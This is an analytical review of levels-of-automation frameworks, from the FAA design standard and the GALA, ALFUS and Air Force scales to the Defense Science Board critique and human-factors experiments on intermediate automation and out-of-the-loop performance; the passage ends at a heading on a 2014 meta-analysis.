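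Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wrote in their 2000 abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is close to what Dekker and Woods later argued. In that respect, it is unfair to charge the model with treating automation as simple substitution. Still, a profile records only how much the machine does at each stage. If high automation of action implementation gives the operator a new job of supervising the machine, the profile does not include that job, and designers will discover it only when they test the system with people.

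The 2008 defence of the concepts also supports the criteria more than the stages, because a designer can measure workload and situation awareness in any set of prototypes, whether or not she describes them by stage and level.

### Use at the FAA

The FAA adopted parts of this work in its human factors design standard. The standard's 2003 chapter cites the 2000 paper and two other sources for the statement that many levels of automation are possible. It then lists the ten levels from highest to lowest, crediting the National Research Council's 1998 report and a 1996 work by Sheridan. It also cites the 1998 report for the advice that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option when a task involves greater uncertainty and risk.

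The chapter has separate sections on information automation, decision aids and control automation. That order resembles the four stages with the first two combined, but the FAA gives no source for its definition of information automation, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the chapter drew on the model. The chapter's section on function allocation also doesn't ask designers to draw up a profile.

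The standard took in research findings as well as the format. The chapter requires designers to keep users actively involved at every level of automation, and cites studies linking passive monitoring to slower emergency responses and loss of knowledge and skill. It also reports laboratory experiments in which alternating ten-minute periods of manual and automatic control did not harm performance.

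The FAA later issued a new edition, the *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), for use by all its departments. The US Department of Transportation's *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (2021) revisited the automation material.

Writing from the FAA, Kaliardos (2022) describes the four-function taxonomy in *Enough Fluff* as an early scheme with two dimensions, and explains that the agency's specialists do not use such categories when they approve an aircraft. They may have to examine hundreds of functions and subfunctions, and for each they need to know exactly what it does, how the manufacturer has implemented it and what the pilots are supposed to do, details that a category would hide. Kaliardos accepts that categories can help to structure research or offer a new perspective.

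### The GALA framework

Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), at Airbus Defence and Space in Germany, revised the model in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, keeping both stages and levels. They took the four stages directly from the 2000 paper. They objected that a single scale has no clear place for a system that makes decisions by itself but gives little help in carrying them out.

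Parasuraman and colleagues numbered the levels only for decision selection. GALA has six levels, from 0 to 5, for every stage, and each number is meant to have the same general meaning across stages. The table paraphrases two of the four stages.

| Level | Information acquisition | Decision selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator looks directly, perhaps with binoculars | The operator thinks of the options and chooses |
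| 1 | The system collects and displays information | The system offers or evaluates options, and the operator may use, change or replace them |
| 2 | It also combines, filters or highlights information, following the operator's settings | It preselects an option, and the operator approves it or chooses another |
| 3 | It follows preset criteria that the operator can change | It preselects an option and proceeds unless the operator vetoes it, with adequate time to do so |
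| 4 | The operator can see the criteria but not change them | It decides and informs the operator |
| 5 | The operator can neither see nor change the criteria | It decides without informing the operator |

From level 2 upwards, the system does much the same filtering at the acquisition stage, and the levels differ in who controls or can see the criteria. A higher number does not necessarily mean that the machine does more work, as is also true of levels 7 to 9 of the 1978 table. But GALA makes the operator's authority over information explicit, which the 2000 paper's low-to-high continuum did not.

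Ruscio and colleagues based the levels mainly on earlier single scales, including the 1978 table and Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, and on their team's experience of using such frameworks. They doubted whether the four stages could describe practised, intuitive action, but kept them. They also provided a decision tree to help analysts assign levels. They had not yet validated the framework when they published it, and they planned to use empirical data to improve its predictions of performance.

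Their worked example is a tool that helps controllers sequence aircraft arriving at an airport. They rate it 3 for information acquisition, 5 for analysis, 2 for decision selection and 0 for action implementation. The tool gathers flight plans, radar and weather data, calculates a sequence and might propose that an aircraft lose two minutes. The controller approves or changes the proposal and speaks to the crew herself. In heavier traffic, the ratings could rise to 3 for decision selection and 4 for action implementation. The tool would then choose instructions, which she could veto, and send the aircraft a required arrival time while she monitored.

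The rating of 5 for analysis is awkward because GALA describes that level as completely decoupled from the human, yet the controller reads the results and acts on them. Under GALA's definition of the level, she also cannot see the criteria behind the analysis, so she cannot inspect the calculation that produced the two-minute delay, although she can refuse the delay.

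## Military autonomy scales for unmanned vehicles

The 1978 table rates a single decision, and the four-stage model rates the parts of one task. American military programmes of the early 2000s needed to rate entire vehicles, and groups of vehicles working together, so that a buyer could specify the required autonomy and check whether the contractor had delivered it.

### What the buyers wanted

In July 2003, US government agencies met at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to compare their needs. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, by Huang, Messina and Albus, reported three reasons for wanting more autonomy. First, a remotely driven vehicle has to send back more data than most radio links can carry, and the link may fail in a tunnel or have to stay silent for stealth. Second, operators who concentrate on a vehicle may neglect their own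 safety. Third, the vehicles then in service needed close control by highly trained people, sometimes several per vehicle.

The agencies had no common way to state how much autonomy they wanted. The Army needed one soonest, because its Future Combat Systems programme, which included the Defense Department's largest planned family of robots, had to state its requirements by October 2003. Other participants wanted benchmarks for judging contractors' claims. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) later reported that decision makers wanted a short statement of what a vehicle must do, while engineers and testers wanted enough detail to verify it.

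Some participants preferred named modes of operation to numbers, because numbers suggest that every step adds the same amount of capability. Others replied that soldiers relate better to numbers, and the group settled on a simple scale up to 10.

Ratings for single vehicles did not carry over well to groups. A single ground vehicle might be at level 5 for mobility, level 3 for reconnaissance and level 4 for communication, but a commander could learn little from a list of such ratings about what a section of several vehicles can do together. The participants suggested rating the joint behaviour instead, for example level 5 for driving in convoy and level 3 for bounding overwatch, in which some vehicles advance while others cover them. The 1978 table cannot represent joint behaviour because it covers one person and one computer. Later in 2003, *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for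 Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* by Huang, Messina and Albus set out three rating tiers, for the subsystem, the vehicle and the group.

### The Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels

The US Air Force Research Laboratory already had a scale, the Autonomous Control Levels. Bruce Clough, who worked there, described it in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). It has eleven rungs, paraphrased here:

| Level | What the rung describes |
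|---|---|
| 0 | A pilot on the ground flies the aircraft |
| 1 | The aircraft carries out a mission planned in advance |
| 2 | The aircraft can change to a different plan |
| 3 | The aircraft responds robustly to faults and events |
| 4 | The aircraft adapts to faults and events |
| 5 | Several vehicles coordinate in real time |
| 6 | Several vehicles cooperate in real time |
| 7 | The vehicles have knowledge of the battlespace |
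| 8 | The vehicles understand the battlespace |
| 9 | A swarm of vehicles understands the battlespace |
| 10 | The vehicles are fully autonomous |

Clough divided each level into four columns, based on Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The columns cover what the vehicle perceives, how it analyses the situation and coordinates with others, what it decides, and what it can do. They resemble the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but Boyd's cycle is enough to explain them, so the resemblance doesn't show that Clough drew on the four-stage model. That model rates each stage separately, whereas a level on the Air Force scale describes all four columns at once. An aircraft with excellent sensors and almost no ability to plan would match a much higher level in the first column than in the third.

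The levels up to 4 mostly rank independence, because each lets the aircraft cope with more before someone on the ground has to step in, while those from level 5 up rank capability. A lone reconnaissance drone that took off, searched an area, handled an engine fault and landed without help would not reach level 5, because it has no other vehicle to coordinate with. A group that coordinated well but asked a person to approve every move could arguably qualify for level 5, despite being less independent.

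The Defense Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005–2030* used a ten-level autonomy scale that runs from remote guidance to fully autonomous swarms. It plotted aircraft such as the Predator and the Global Hawk by level and year, and set higher levels as dated targets for planned combat aircraft. The levels are only ordinal, so the slope of a line through the points doesn't measure how fast autonomy rises.

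### The three axes of ALFUS

The agencies that met at NIST continued as a working group and had held 17 workshops by August 2007. The group called its framework Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). Clough was among the contributors, and the Air Force Research Laboratory hosted the seventh workshop in 2004, where contractors demonstrated a tool for calculating autonomy levels.

The group used a washing machine to explain why it wanted more than one axis. The machine needs no human help during a wash, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its task is simple and nothing in the drum surprises it. A scale of human involvement alone would put it near the top. ALFUS therefore has three axes, each with its own measures:

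- **Human independence** covers how little the vehicle needs people. Its measures include the share of mission time in which an operator intervenes, the share of the plan that people wrote beforehand, and the operator's workload. Another is the kind of instruction the operator gives, which can range from moving a single actuator to assigning a whole mission.
- **Mission complexity** covers the difficulty of the job. Its measures include how many subtasks the mission contains, how much the vehicles must collaborate, and how much planning happens during the mission.
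- **Environmental complexity** covers the difficulty of the surroundings, including how fast they change and how well the vehicle can recognise what is around it.

The solution ratio, one measure on the third axis, is the number of moves open to a vehicle divided by the number that would serve its mission. In the middle of a flat, empty field every move works, so the ratio is 1. If only 4 of 20 possible moves work, it is 5, and if none works, it is infinite. The ratio doesn't measure how hard a move is to make. A vehicle may have a ratio of 1 on both a broad bridge and one barely wider than its wheels, but the narrow bridge is much harder to cross. The group added a separate rating for this difficulty, ranging from open ground to a gap too narrow for the vehicle, but had not yet defined a scale for the ratio itself.

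At first the group used "level of autonomy" for all three axes together. It later restricted the term to the human independence axis and called the combination "contextual autonomous capability". The new terms partly separated how independently a vehicle acts from how well it performs.

Huang and colleagues gave reference descriptions for several points on each axis:

| Level | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
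|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote control | The simplest tasks | Static and simple |
| Around 1 | The human decides and sets waypoints, interacting for 66–95% of the time | Tasks for one subsystem | Static and simple, with low risk |
| Around 4 | The human approves decisions and sets tactical goals, interacting for 36–65% of the time | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited planning on the move | Changing but simple, with medium risk |
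| Around 7 | The vehicle informs the human, who sets strategic goals and interacts for 6–35% of the time | Tasks for a team, with much planning on the move | Complex, fast-changing and hostile, with high risk |
| 10 | The vehicle works alone, with almost no human interaction | Joint missions by teams of teams, planned entirely on the move | The smallest margin for error and the greatest uncertainty |

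The human-independence column combines authority over decisions with time spent interacting, and the two can correspond to different levels. For example, an operator who watches a screen for an hour and approves one missile launch interacts for only seconds, which fits the top of the column, but the operator's authority to approve the launch fits around level 4.

### How the measures become scores

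To score a vehicle, an analyst breaks its mission into subtasks and rates each of the smallest ones on every relevant measure. The analyst averages these ratings to score each subtask, then averages the subtask scores to score each larger task, up to the whole mission, which gets one score per axis. Weights can make some measures or subtasks count for more than others.

In Huang and colleagues' example of a reconnaissance mission, moving to a standoff position scores 6 on one measure of mission complexity, weighted 1, and 8 on another, weighted 1.2. The combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2, or 7.8.

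An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. Dividing by the number of measures instead means that a subtask that scored 10 on both measures would receive 11 on a scale that ends at 10. The group had not yet decided whether weights should add up to a fixed total. Until it had guidelines, it allowed only weights of 0 and 1 for the measures, so an analyst could include or exclude a measure but not fine-tune its weight.

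Averages can also hide a weakness that would stop the mission. A vehicle with good tactics but poor perception would get a middling score, even though it could not apply those tactics to objects it failed to detect. Huang and colleagues suggested using the lower of the two scores in such cases.

Both methods require a given score to mean the same thing on different measures. Averaging also requires equal steps between scores, but the group conceded that the steps between autonomy levels might be unequal and partly subjective.

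### Two vehicles with the same total

The reference descriptions can be used to compare two hypothetical vehicles. The first is a bomb-disposal robot in a collapsed building. A technician steers it for 90 percent of the mission, so its human independence is around level 1. Its mission complexity is around level 4, because a single vehicle searches for the device with some replanning, and its environmental complexity is around level 7 because the rubble is unstable. The second is a survey drone over an empty plain. Its operator names an area, then interacts with the drone for 10 percent of the mission while it plans its own route. It scores around 7 for human independence, 4 for mission complexity and 1 for environmental complexity.

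| | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Survey drone | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The robot and the drone both have a mean of 4, but if the radio fails, the robot stops in the rubble while the drone finishes its survey. A 4 on the first axis would mean that the operator approves decisions and interacts with the vehicle about half the time, which is true of neither vehicle.

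Weighting the scores does not solve the problem, because the order then depends on the buyer's priorities, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell what those were. If the buyer doubles the weight of human independence, the drone leads by 4.75 to 3.25, but the robot leads by the same margin if the buyer doubles the weight of the environment instead.

The ALFUS group asked whether a designer should treat three profiles with the same total of 15 as equivalent: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. The general view was that a single index was too simple, although an appendix still explored one. In that scheme, each of the three axes contributes 0 to 3 points, so a total of 6 can come from 2 + 2 + 2 or from 3 + 3 + 0. A vehicle under full remote control could therefore get the same total as one with moderate independence if its mission and surroundings were hard enough.

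Three separate scores avoid that result but have other problems. The group could not fully separate the mission from the environment, because every mission takes place in an environment, and it considered merging the two axes. The environment score also depends on the vehicle, since a large vehicle crosses a wide ditch more easily and a small one fits over a narrow bridge. A longer arm or a better camera can raise a vehicle's mission and environment scores without changing what the operator does. The group considered a fourth axis for such equipment but did not decide whether to add it.

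### What ALFUS took from earlier research

ALFUS has documented links to the older scales. The report on the first workshop cites Clough's paper and Sheridan's 1992 book. The 2007 volume cites both, along with the 2005 roadmap and the four-stage paper of 2000. It also records a proposal to use the levels of Sheridan and his colleagues, under the name "robotic independence", as one measure of human independence, which is one of ALFUS's three axes. The group left the proposal for further study.

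Huang and colleagues also cite research on operators, including studies of workload and established methods for measuring it. They warn that people must be able to monitor even a fully autonomous vehicle effectively, or they may struggle to intervene when they have to.

ALFUS scoring makes little use of this knowledge. Lower operator workload raises a vehicle's score for human independence, so a vehicle that leaves its operator with nothing to do scores very well. Bainbridge had warned against that arrangement. No ALFUS measure records how well the operator takes over after a failure.

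The measures of mission complexity include situation awareness, divided into the same three parts as in Endsley's definition but assessed for the vehicle instead of the operator. A vehicle could therefore score highly even if the person responsible for it did not know what it was doing.

At the first workshop, some participants objected to treating human and robot involvement as fractions that add up to one. They thought well-designed interaction at a higher level, such as choosing goals instead of steering, could make the whole system more capable. Seventeen years after the workshop, Shneiderman made a similar objection to the 1978 scale. ALFUS did not adopt the idea in its main axis, where the score rises as the human's share of the time falls.

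### The move into SAE

The ALFUS group later became part of SAE, which also publishes the driving-automation standard J3016. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2004; second version 2008) reports that the group formed the Performance Measures Subcommittee of SAE's AS-4 Unmanned Systems Committee. The chair of AS-4 was already one of the main contributors to ALFUS.

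SAE published both scales, but a different committee, the one for on-road automated vehicles, wrote J3016. ALFUS had some contact with road transport. It listed two contributors from the Federal Highway Administration, and its eighth workshop included a briefing on the Department of Transportation's intelligent transport work. These contacts make influence possible but do not document it.

ALFUS terminology was adopted more widely than ALFUS scores. By 2007, two ASTM International standards and a Defense Department guide to the safety of unmanned systems had drawn on the group's terms. The contractors for Future Combat Systems wrote their own five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. Huang and colleagues considered these consistent with ALFUS, which allowed each programme to define its own levels. This made the framework easier to adopt but less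 useful for comparison, because level 3 in one programme might not match level 3 in another.

### The case against levels

The strongest official criticism of autonomy levels came from the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense that wanted the military to use more autonomy. A task force it set up reviewed many studies of autonomy levels funded by the Department of Defense. The board's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department abandon the levels.

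The task force argued that levels direct attention to the computer, when the result depends on how people and computers work together. A single level also cannot describe a whole mission, as the scales suggest it can, because many functions run at the same time and each can have a different division of work. For example, a drone that holds its course by itself while its operator decides what to photograph is at a high level for navigation and a low one for choosing targets. If the radio link then fails, the computer turns the drone back to base, and the division of work changes.

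The Defense Science Board task force objected most strongly to using levels as a development roadmap. A programme that aims for the next level will build the functions that define it, whether or not the mission needs them. The task force blamed this practice for brittle designs, which work in expected conditions and fail in others. The services then needed extra people to make up for these failures. The task force also thought that a scale ending in full autonomy increased commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines, although people supervise every such system to some degree.

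The board traced most of the roadmaps to popular versions of Sheridan's work, which it said readers had misunderstood. It believed that Sheridan had offered a vocabulary and that planners had turned it into a series of milestones. This fits Sheridan's own account. Like some other later authors, the board connected this early work with NASA instead of undersea research. It did not name the roadmaps, so its remark does not establish a link between the 1978 table and the Air Force scale in particular.

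The report cites two works by David Woods, who in 2002 had joined Dekker in criticizing the allocation of functions. It shares the human factors critics' emphasis on how people and machines coordinate.

The task force's evidence that levels caused harm is weaker than its conclusion suggests. It drew on its review of studies and programmes, and did not compare projects that used levels with similar projects that did not. It also gave other reasons for the military's difficulties, including the rush to send vehicles to war before anyone had worked out how to use them. The task force would need such a comparison to show that levels caused brittle designs, although its argument that one level cannot describe a mission holds without it.

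### What the board proposed instead

The board proposed that designers examine a system from three viewpoints. The first, the cognitive echelon view, asks who uses the autonomy: the operator of one vehicle, the leader of a team or the commander of a mission. The second follows the mission through time, because the best division of work during take-off may not suit a search or a sudden change of target. The third examines five trade-offs that affect the whole system:

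| Trade-off | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal results or resilience | More precise results in familiar situations | Brittleness |
| Efficient or thorough planning | Balanced use of computing resources | Difficulty leaving a wrong plan |
| Central or distributed control | Action at the appropriate level of command | High cost of coordination |
| Local or global view | A balance between area covered and detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
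| Short-term or long-term goals | Trust, and risks suited to the priorities | A breakdown in collaboration |

For instance, a designer might build a route planner to find the shortest route under expected conditions. The first row prompts the designer to ask what happens if a bridge on that route is out, and the second to ask how easily the operator can make the vehicle drop the plan.

The framework suits design reviews better than purchasing. It gives a team good questions, but two teams could answer all of them and still give a buyer nothing to compare. The military users at the ALFUS workshops had wanted a way to state a minimum requirement and test against it, which the board's three views don't provide.

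### What defenders of levels can answer

ALFUS had already addressed part of the board's criticism. It let analysts rate single tasks and subsystems as well as vehicles, and it distinguished a vehicle's nominal level from its level at a given moment. The objection to one fixed level per mission therefore applies more to the roadmaps than to ALFUS. But Huang and colleagues admitted that rating every task under all expected conditions would require an enormous effort. The result would also no longer be the short statement that decision makers had asked for.

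Panos Antsaklis, an electrical engineer at the University of Notre Dame, defends measurement on other grounds. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, he defines autonomy by a system's ability to achieve its goals under uncertainty, however it does so. A tester can then set a goal, vary the conditions and measure how much variation the system can handle. This definition answers the complaint that levels reward functions for their own sake, since only results count. It does less to address the board's concern about the human role, because it ignores how the goals are achieved and so doesn't show how the work is divided between human and machine.

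Others kept the idea of a scale but replaced the single line with several dimensions. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* calls the search for a unified set of levels futile and separates the human's command relationship with the machine, the machine's complexity and the type of decision it automates. Only the first corresponds closely to an ALFUS axis. ALFUS has no axis for the third, which matters greatly for weapons because a vehicle that chooses its own route and one that chooses its own targets may need equally little human help.

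New scales continued to appear. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them at the drone company Exyn Technologies, proposed levels for aerial autonomy. They acknowledged that many scales had been proposed since about 2002, but hoped the industry would agree on theirs. Exyn sells autonomous drones and so has an interest in how such a scale ranks them, but the proposal also shows that demand for a common measure continued despite the board's advice.

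The board's alternative had some effect inside the Defense Department. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry, repeated the board's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework. A later study by the Defense Science Board focused on building trust in autonomous systems and removing barriers to their use.

The department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, uses categories rather than numbered levels. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive classifies a weapon by who makes one decision, the selection of targets, which is closer to the 1978 table than to a roadmap that gives a whole aircraft a single number.

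## Experiments that compared intermediate levels

Human factors researchers used levels of automation as experimental conditions, whereas military laboratories used them to specify what they wanted to buy. From the 1990s onwards, the researchers had people work at different levels in a simulator, made the automation fail and measured how well people coped. They hypothesized that people who still do part of a task know more about its state than people who only watch, and so recover faster when the automation fails.

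Any step in the hypothesis could be wrong. An operator who still does some of the work should be quicker to notice and understand a failure, because she handles the information actively and gets feedback from her own actions. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 flight over the Pacific in which an engine gradually failed. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't know about the engine until the autopilot failed too. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the aircraft pulling to one side.

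If the hypothesis is right, some intermediate level should keep most of the benefit of automation in normal operation and most of a manual operator's ability to recover from failures.

### The navigation experiment of 1995

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend decisions. MITRE summarises their five conditions:

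| Condition | The expert system | The person |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Does nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides and acts | Has to agree |
| Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can only veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Does nothing |

Consensual AI closely resembles level 5 of the 1978 table, where the computer acts if the human approves, and monitored AI closely resembles level 6, where the computer acts unless the human objects.

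The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. In MITRE's redrawing of a chart from the paper, the percentage of correct responses is highest for manual control and lowest for full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss of awareness.

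This is the clearest support for the hypothesis among the early experiments. It doesn't show whether poor awareness caused the slow decisions, since taking a decision away from someone could affect both. It also doesn't show which part of the work a person needs to keep. Moving from decision support to consensual AI shifts both deciding and acting to the system, so either change could explain a difference between the two conditions.

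### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

Endsley and Kaber separated the parts of the work. They identified four functions that air traffic control, piloting, manufacturing and the remote control of robots have in common, and assigned each one to the human, the computer or both. Monitoring means scanning displays to see what the system is doing. Generating means thinking of options, selecting means choosing one, and implementing means carrying it out. Kaber and Endsley set out the resulting levels as follows:

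| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
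| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Kaber and Endsley cite the 1978 table and describe it as an earlier set of levels made by assigning functions to a human or a computer. But their taxonomy omits the acts of approving and telling and includes only parts of the job itself. Its functions also resemble the four stages of the 2000 model, although that model puts generating and selecting options in one stage.

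A higher level is not always more automated. From level 3 to level 4, the computer begins to share in generating options, but the human regains a share in implementing them. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selecting an option, but the human regains a share in generating them. Whether level 8 is more automated than level 7 depends on whether selecting or generating options matters more.

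Four functions with three possible assignments each give 81 combinations, of which the taxonomy lists ten. None of the ten has the computer select an action and the human carry it out. The collision-avoidance system on airliners works this way when it issues an instruction to climb and the pilots follow it.

### The experiment with the ten levels

Endsley and Kaber compared the levels using a simulation based on an earlier task by Tulga and Sheridan. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline in the centre of a screen. Operators earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the deadline. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so operators needed a strategy.

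Thirty university students each performed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to work manually for a minute after each failure. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation at three random moments and asked the student about its state. This is the usual way to measure situation awareness, because experimenters can check the answers against what was on the screen.

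According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, automating implementation helped people most, but only while the automation worked. Students processed considerably more boxes under Action Support and Batch Processing than by hand. After the automation failed, students recovered less well if their level had given them no part in implementation.

The reason probably has more to do with attention than with lost skill. In Batch Processing, students chose boxes in advance and queued them for the computer to eliminate. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who were planning their next moves paid less attention to the current state of the system, including the fact that it had failed. People can therefore be out of the loop even when they are busy, if their work doesn't involve watching what the system is doing now.

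Students also processed fewer boxes when they and the computer both generated options than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley thought the extra role might have overloaded the students. A student with a list of suggestions had to read it, compare it with her own plan and decide whether to change the plan while the boxes were moving. The studies of computer aid that Bainbridge reviewed had included a similar case, in which checking the computer added to the operators' work.

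The results for joint generation were different when measured by missed boxes. Students missed the most boxes under manual control and the fewest under Rigid System and Automated Decision Making, even though the human and the computer generate the options together in Automated Decision Making. A designer's choice of level would therefore depend on whether the amount of work done matters more than what gets overlooked.

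Automating selection had little effect on performance, but students reported lower workload and better understood which boxes had priority and how far along each one was. This improvement in comprehension appeared at every level where the computer did or shared the selecting, including Full Automation. Students' answers about what was on the screen and what would happen next did not differ significantly between levels.

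None of these three levels came out well on every measure:

| | Action Support | Batch Processing | Automated Decision Making |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boxes processed while the automation worked** | Many | Many | Fewer |
| **Recovery after a failure** | Better | Worse | Worse |
| **Comprehension** | Poorer | Poorer | Better |

Students in Automated Decision Making understood the task better than those in Action Support but recovered worse. This result fits poorly with the hypothesis that awareness helps people recover. Kaber and Endsley attributed the better comprehension to a lighter load, because students who did not have to select had more time to look at the boxes. If so, awareness improved because the computer took work away, whereas the argument for intermediate levels was that people should keep some.

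Kaber and Endsley nevertheless concluded that the experiment showed the potential benefits of choosing levels carefully, and they expected safety to improve at nuclear plants and refineries. The design doesn't support conclusions that strong. If the experimenters spread the trials evenly, each level had only six trials with failures and six with questions about awareness. The students also expected to take over, because the automation failed every few minutes. A refinery operator may go months without a failure, and a large part of the out-of-the-loop problem is that operators don't expect one.

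### A changing division of work

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both the level of automation and how long it was on. In adaptive automation, control passes back and forth between the person and the computer during a task. Operators worked at an intermediate level for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time and by hand for the rest. The experimenters compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control.

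Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, gives a matching account and probably describes the same experiment, so the two should not count as separate evidence. Thirty people performed a dynamic control task while monitoring a gauge. The levels were Batch Processing, Shared Control, Blended Decision Making, Supervisory Control and Full Automation.

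People performed best on the main task under Batch Processing, the lowest of the five levels. They had higher situation awareness at intermediate levels, particularly where the computer helped with decisions, but this didn't improve performance or reduce workload. The proportion of time the automation was on had more effect on gauge monitoring, which was better when the main task was automated for longer.

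Batch Processing did not produce its best performance at the longest automated share of time, so a designer could not simply combine the best level with the best share. Kaber and Endsley still read their results as generally supporting intermediate levels, because awareness had improved. That reading is reasonable if awareness is valuable in itself or as a safeguard against trouble. The results are weaker support for the claim that awareness improves performance, because the highest awareness and the best performance occurred at different levels.

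### Pilots with partial and full automation

Endsley or Kaber was an author on all of these experiments. Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida from outside that group, reported another test in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2013). Twelve pilots with about 100 to 5,500 hours of flying did three jobs at once in a simulator. They followed a path through the sky, watched five lights and four gauges for abnormal readings, and dealt with targets on the ground.

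Only the targeting was automated. Under full automation, the computer found each target, identified it as a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and fired the matching weapon. Under partial automation, the computer did everything except fire, but the pilot checked its choice and released the weapon. Each pilot also did all three jobs by hand in separate trials.

Pilots corrected an abnormal light or gauge in 3.28 seconds on average with partial automation, which left them the decision to fire, and in 3.81 seconds with full automation. But they followed the flight path most accurately with full automation and least accurately by hand. Their workload ratings did not differ, although Hancock had expected full automation to feel more demanding because it left pilots responsible for weapons they didn't control.

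Both differences between partial and full automation are barely statistically significant. With twelve pilots, a paired comparison needs a *t* value (the average difference divided by its standard error) of about 2.20 to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. The values were 2.28 for the gauges and 2.25 for the flight path, so one unusual pilot could have changed either result.

Keeping count of targets may also have slowed the pilots' responses to the gauges. Before the fully automated trial, the experimenters reminded pilots that they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Hancock did this so that they would not ignore the targeting, but the counting could account for part of the half-second delay.

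Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but acknowledged that it is hard to say how much tracking error a faster response to a gauge is worth. A small error in height can be fatal in low flying, so a designer might well prefer the better tracking. The setup of the trials provides a stronger argument for his conclusion. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. Under full automation, nearly all the pilots noticed, but only after the weapon had been released. Under partial automation, a pilot who noticed could decline to fire.

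### Why "intermediate" is not one condition

The experiments' effects depended on which function people shared with the computer and on what else they had to do. They don't show that the middle of a scale is better than its ends. Action Support and Batch Processing, for example, are neighbours on Endsley and Kaber's scale and differ only in whether the human takes part in implementation, but that difference changed how well students recovered.

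In the 1995 experiment, decision support meant that the person chose and acted with the help of suggestions, but in the 1999 taxonomy it means that the person chooses and the computer acts. Someone who compared the two experiments by the names of their conditions would miss this difference in who acts, which affected recovery more than who performed any other function.

The experiments disagree most about situation awareness. Full automation was associated with the poorest results in the navigation task but some of the best comprehension in the box task, while the 2004 results favoured intermediate levels. A possible explanation is that automation makes people passive, which reduces their understanding, but also frees their time, which can increase it. Free time may matter more when there are too many boxes to eliminate, and passivity may matter more in a slower task, where people have time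 to think anyway. This would fit the results, but none of these experiments tested it by varying the pace of a single task.

The findings on monitoring also differ. People in the 2004 experiment watched their gauge better when the main task was automated for longer, whereas Hancock's pilots responded to theirs faster when they kept part of the targeting. Both findings could be right, because the 2004 experiment varied how long the task was automated and Hancock's varied how much of it was automated. But together they show that more involvement in one task doesn't always improve attention to another.

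Some later work automated one function at a time. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing* used a simulation of approach control with a manual mode and separate modes for acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and implementing actions. This design makes it easier to tell which function produced an effect. In 2014, other researchers pooled many experiments to look for an overall pattern across stages and levels of automation.

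None of the simulator trials lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's concern that skills fade over years of disuse. MITRE summarises two studies of working pilots that come closer to testing it, but they reached different conclusions. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006) used instructors' ratings of 110 professional pilots and reported weaker manual flying among those who used automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that they had kept their manual control and instrument scanning but had lost some of the cognitive skills of flying. If the second result is typical, pilots who spent more time at the controls would be practising skills they had kept, and they would also need to practise navigating and recognising failures without help.

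## The 2014 meta-analysis and the dispute over it

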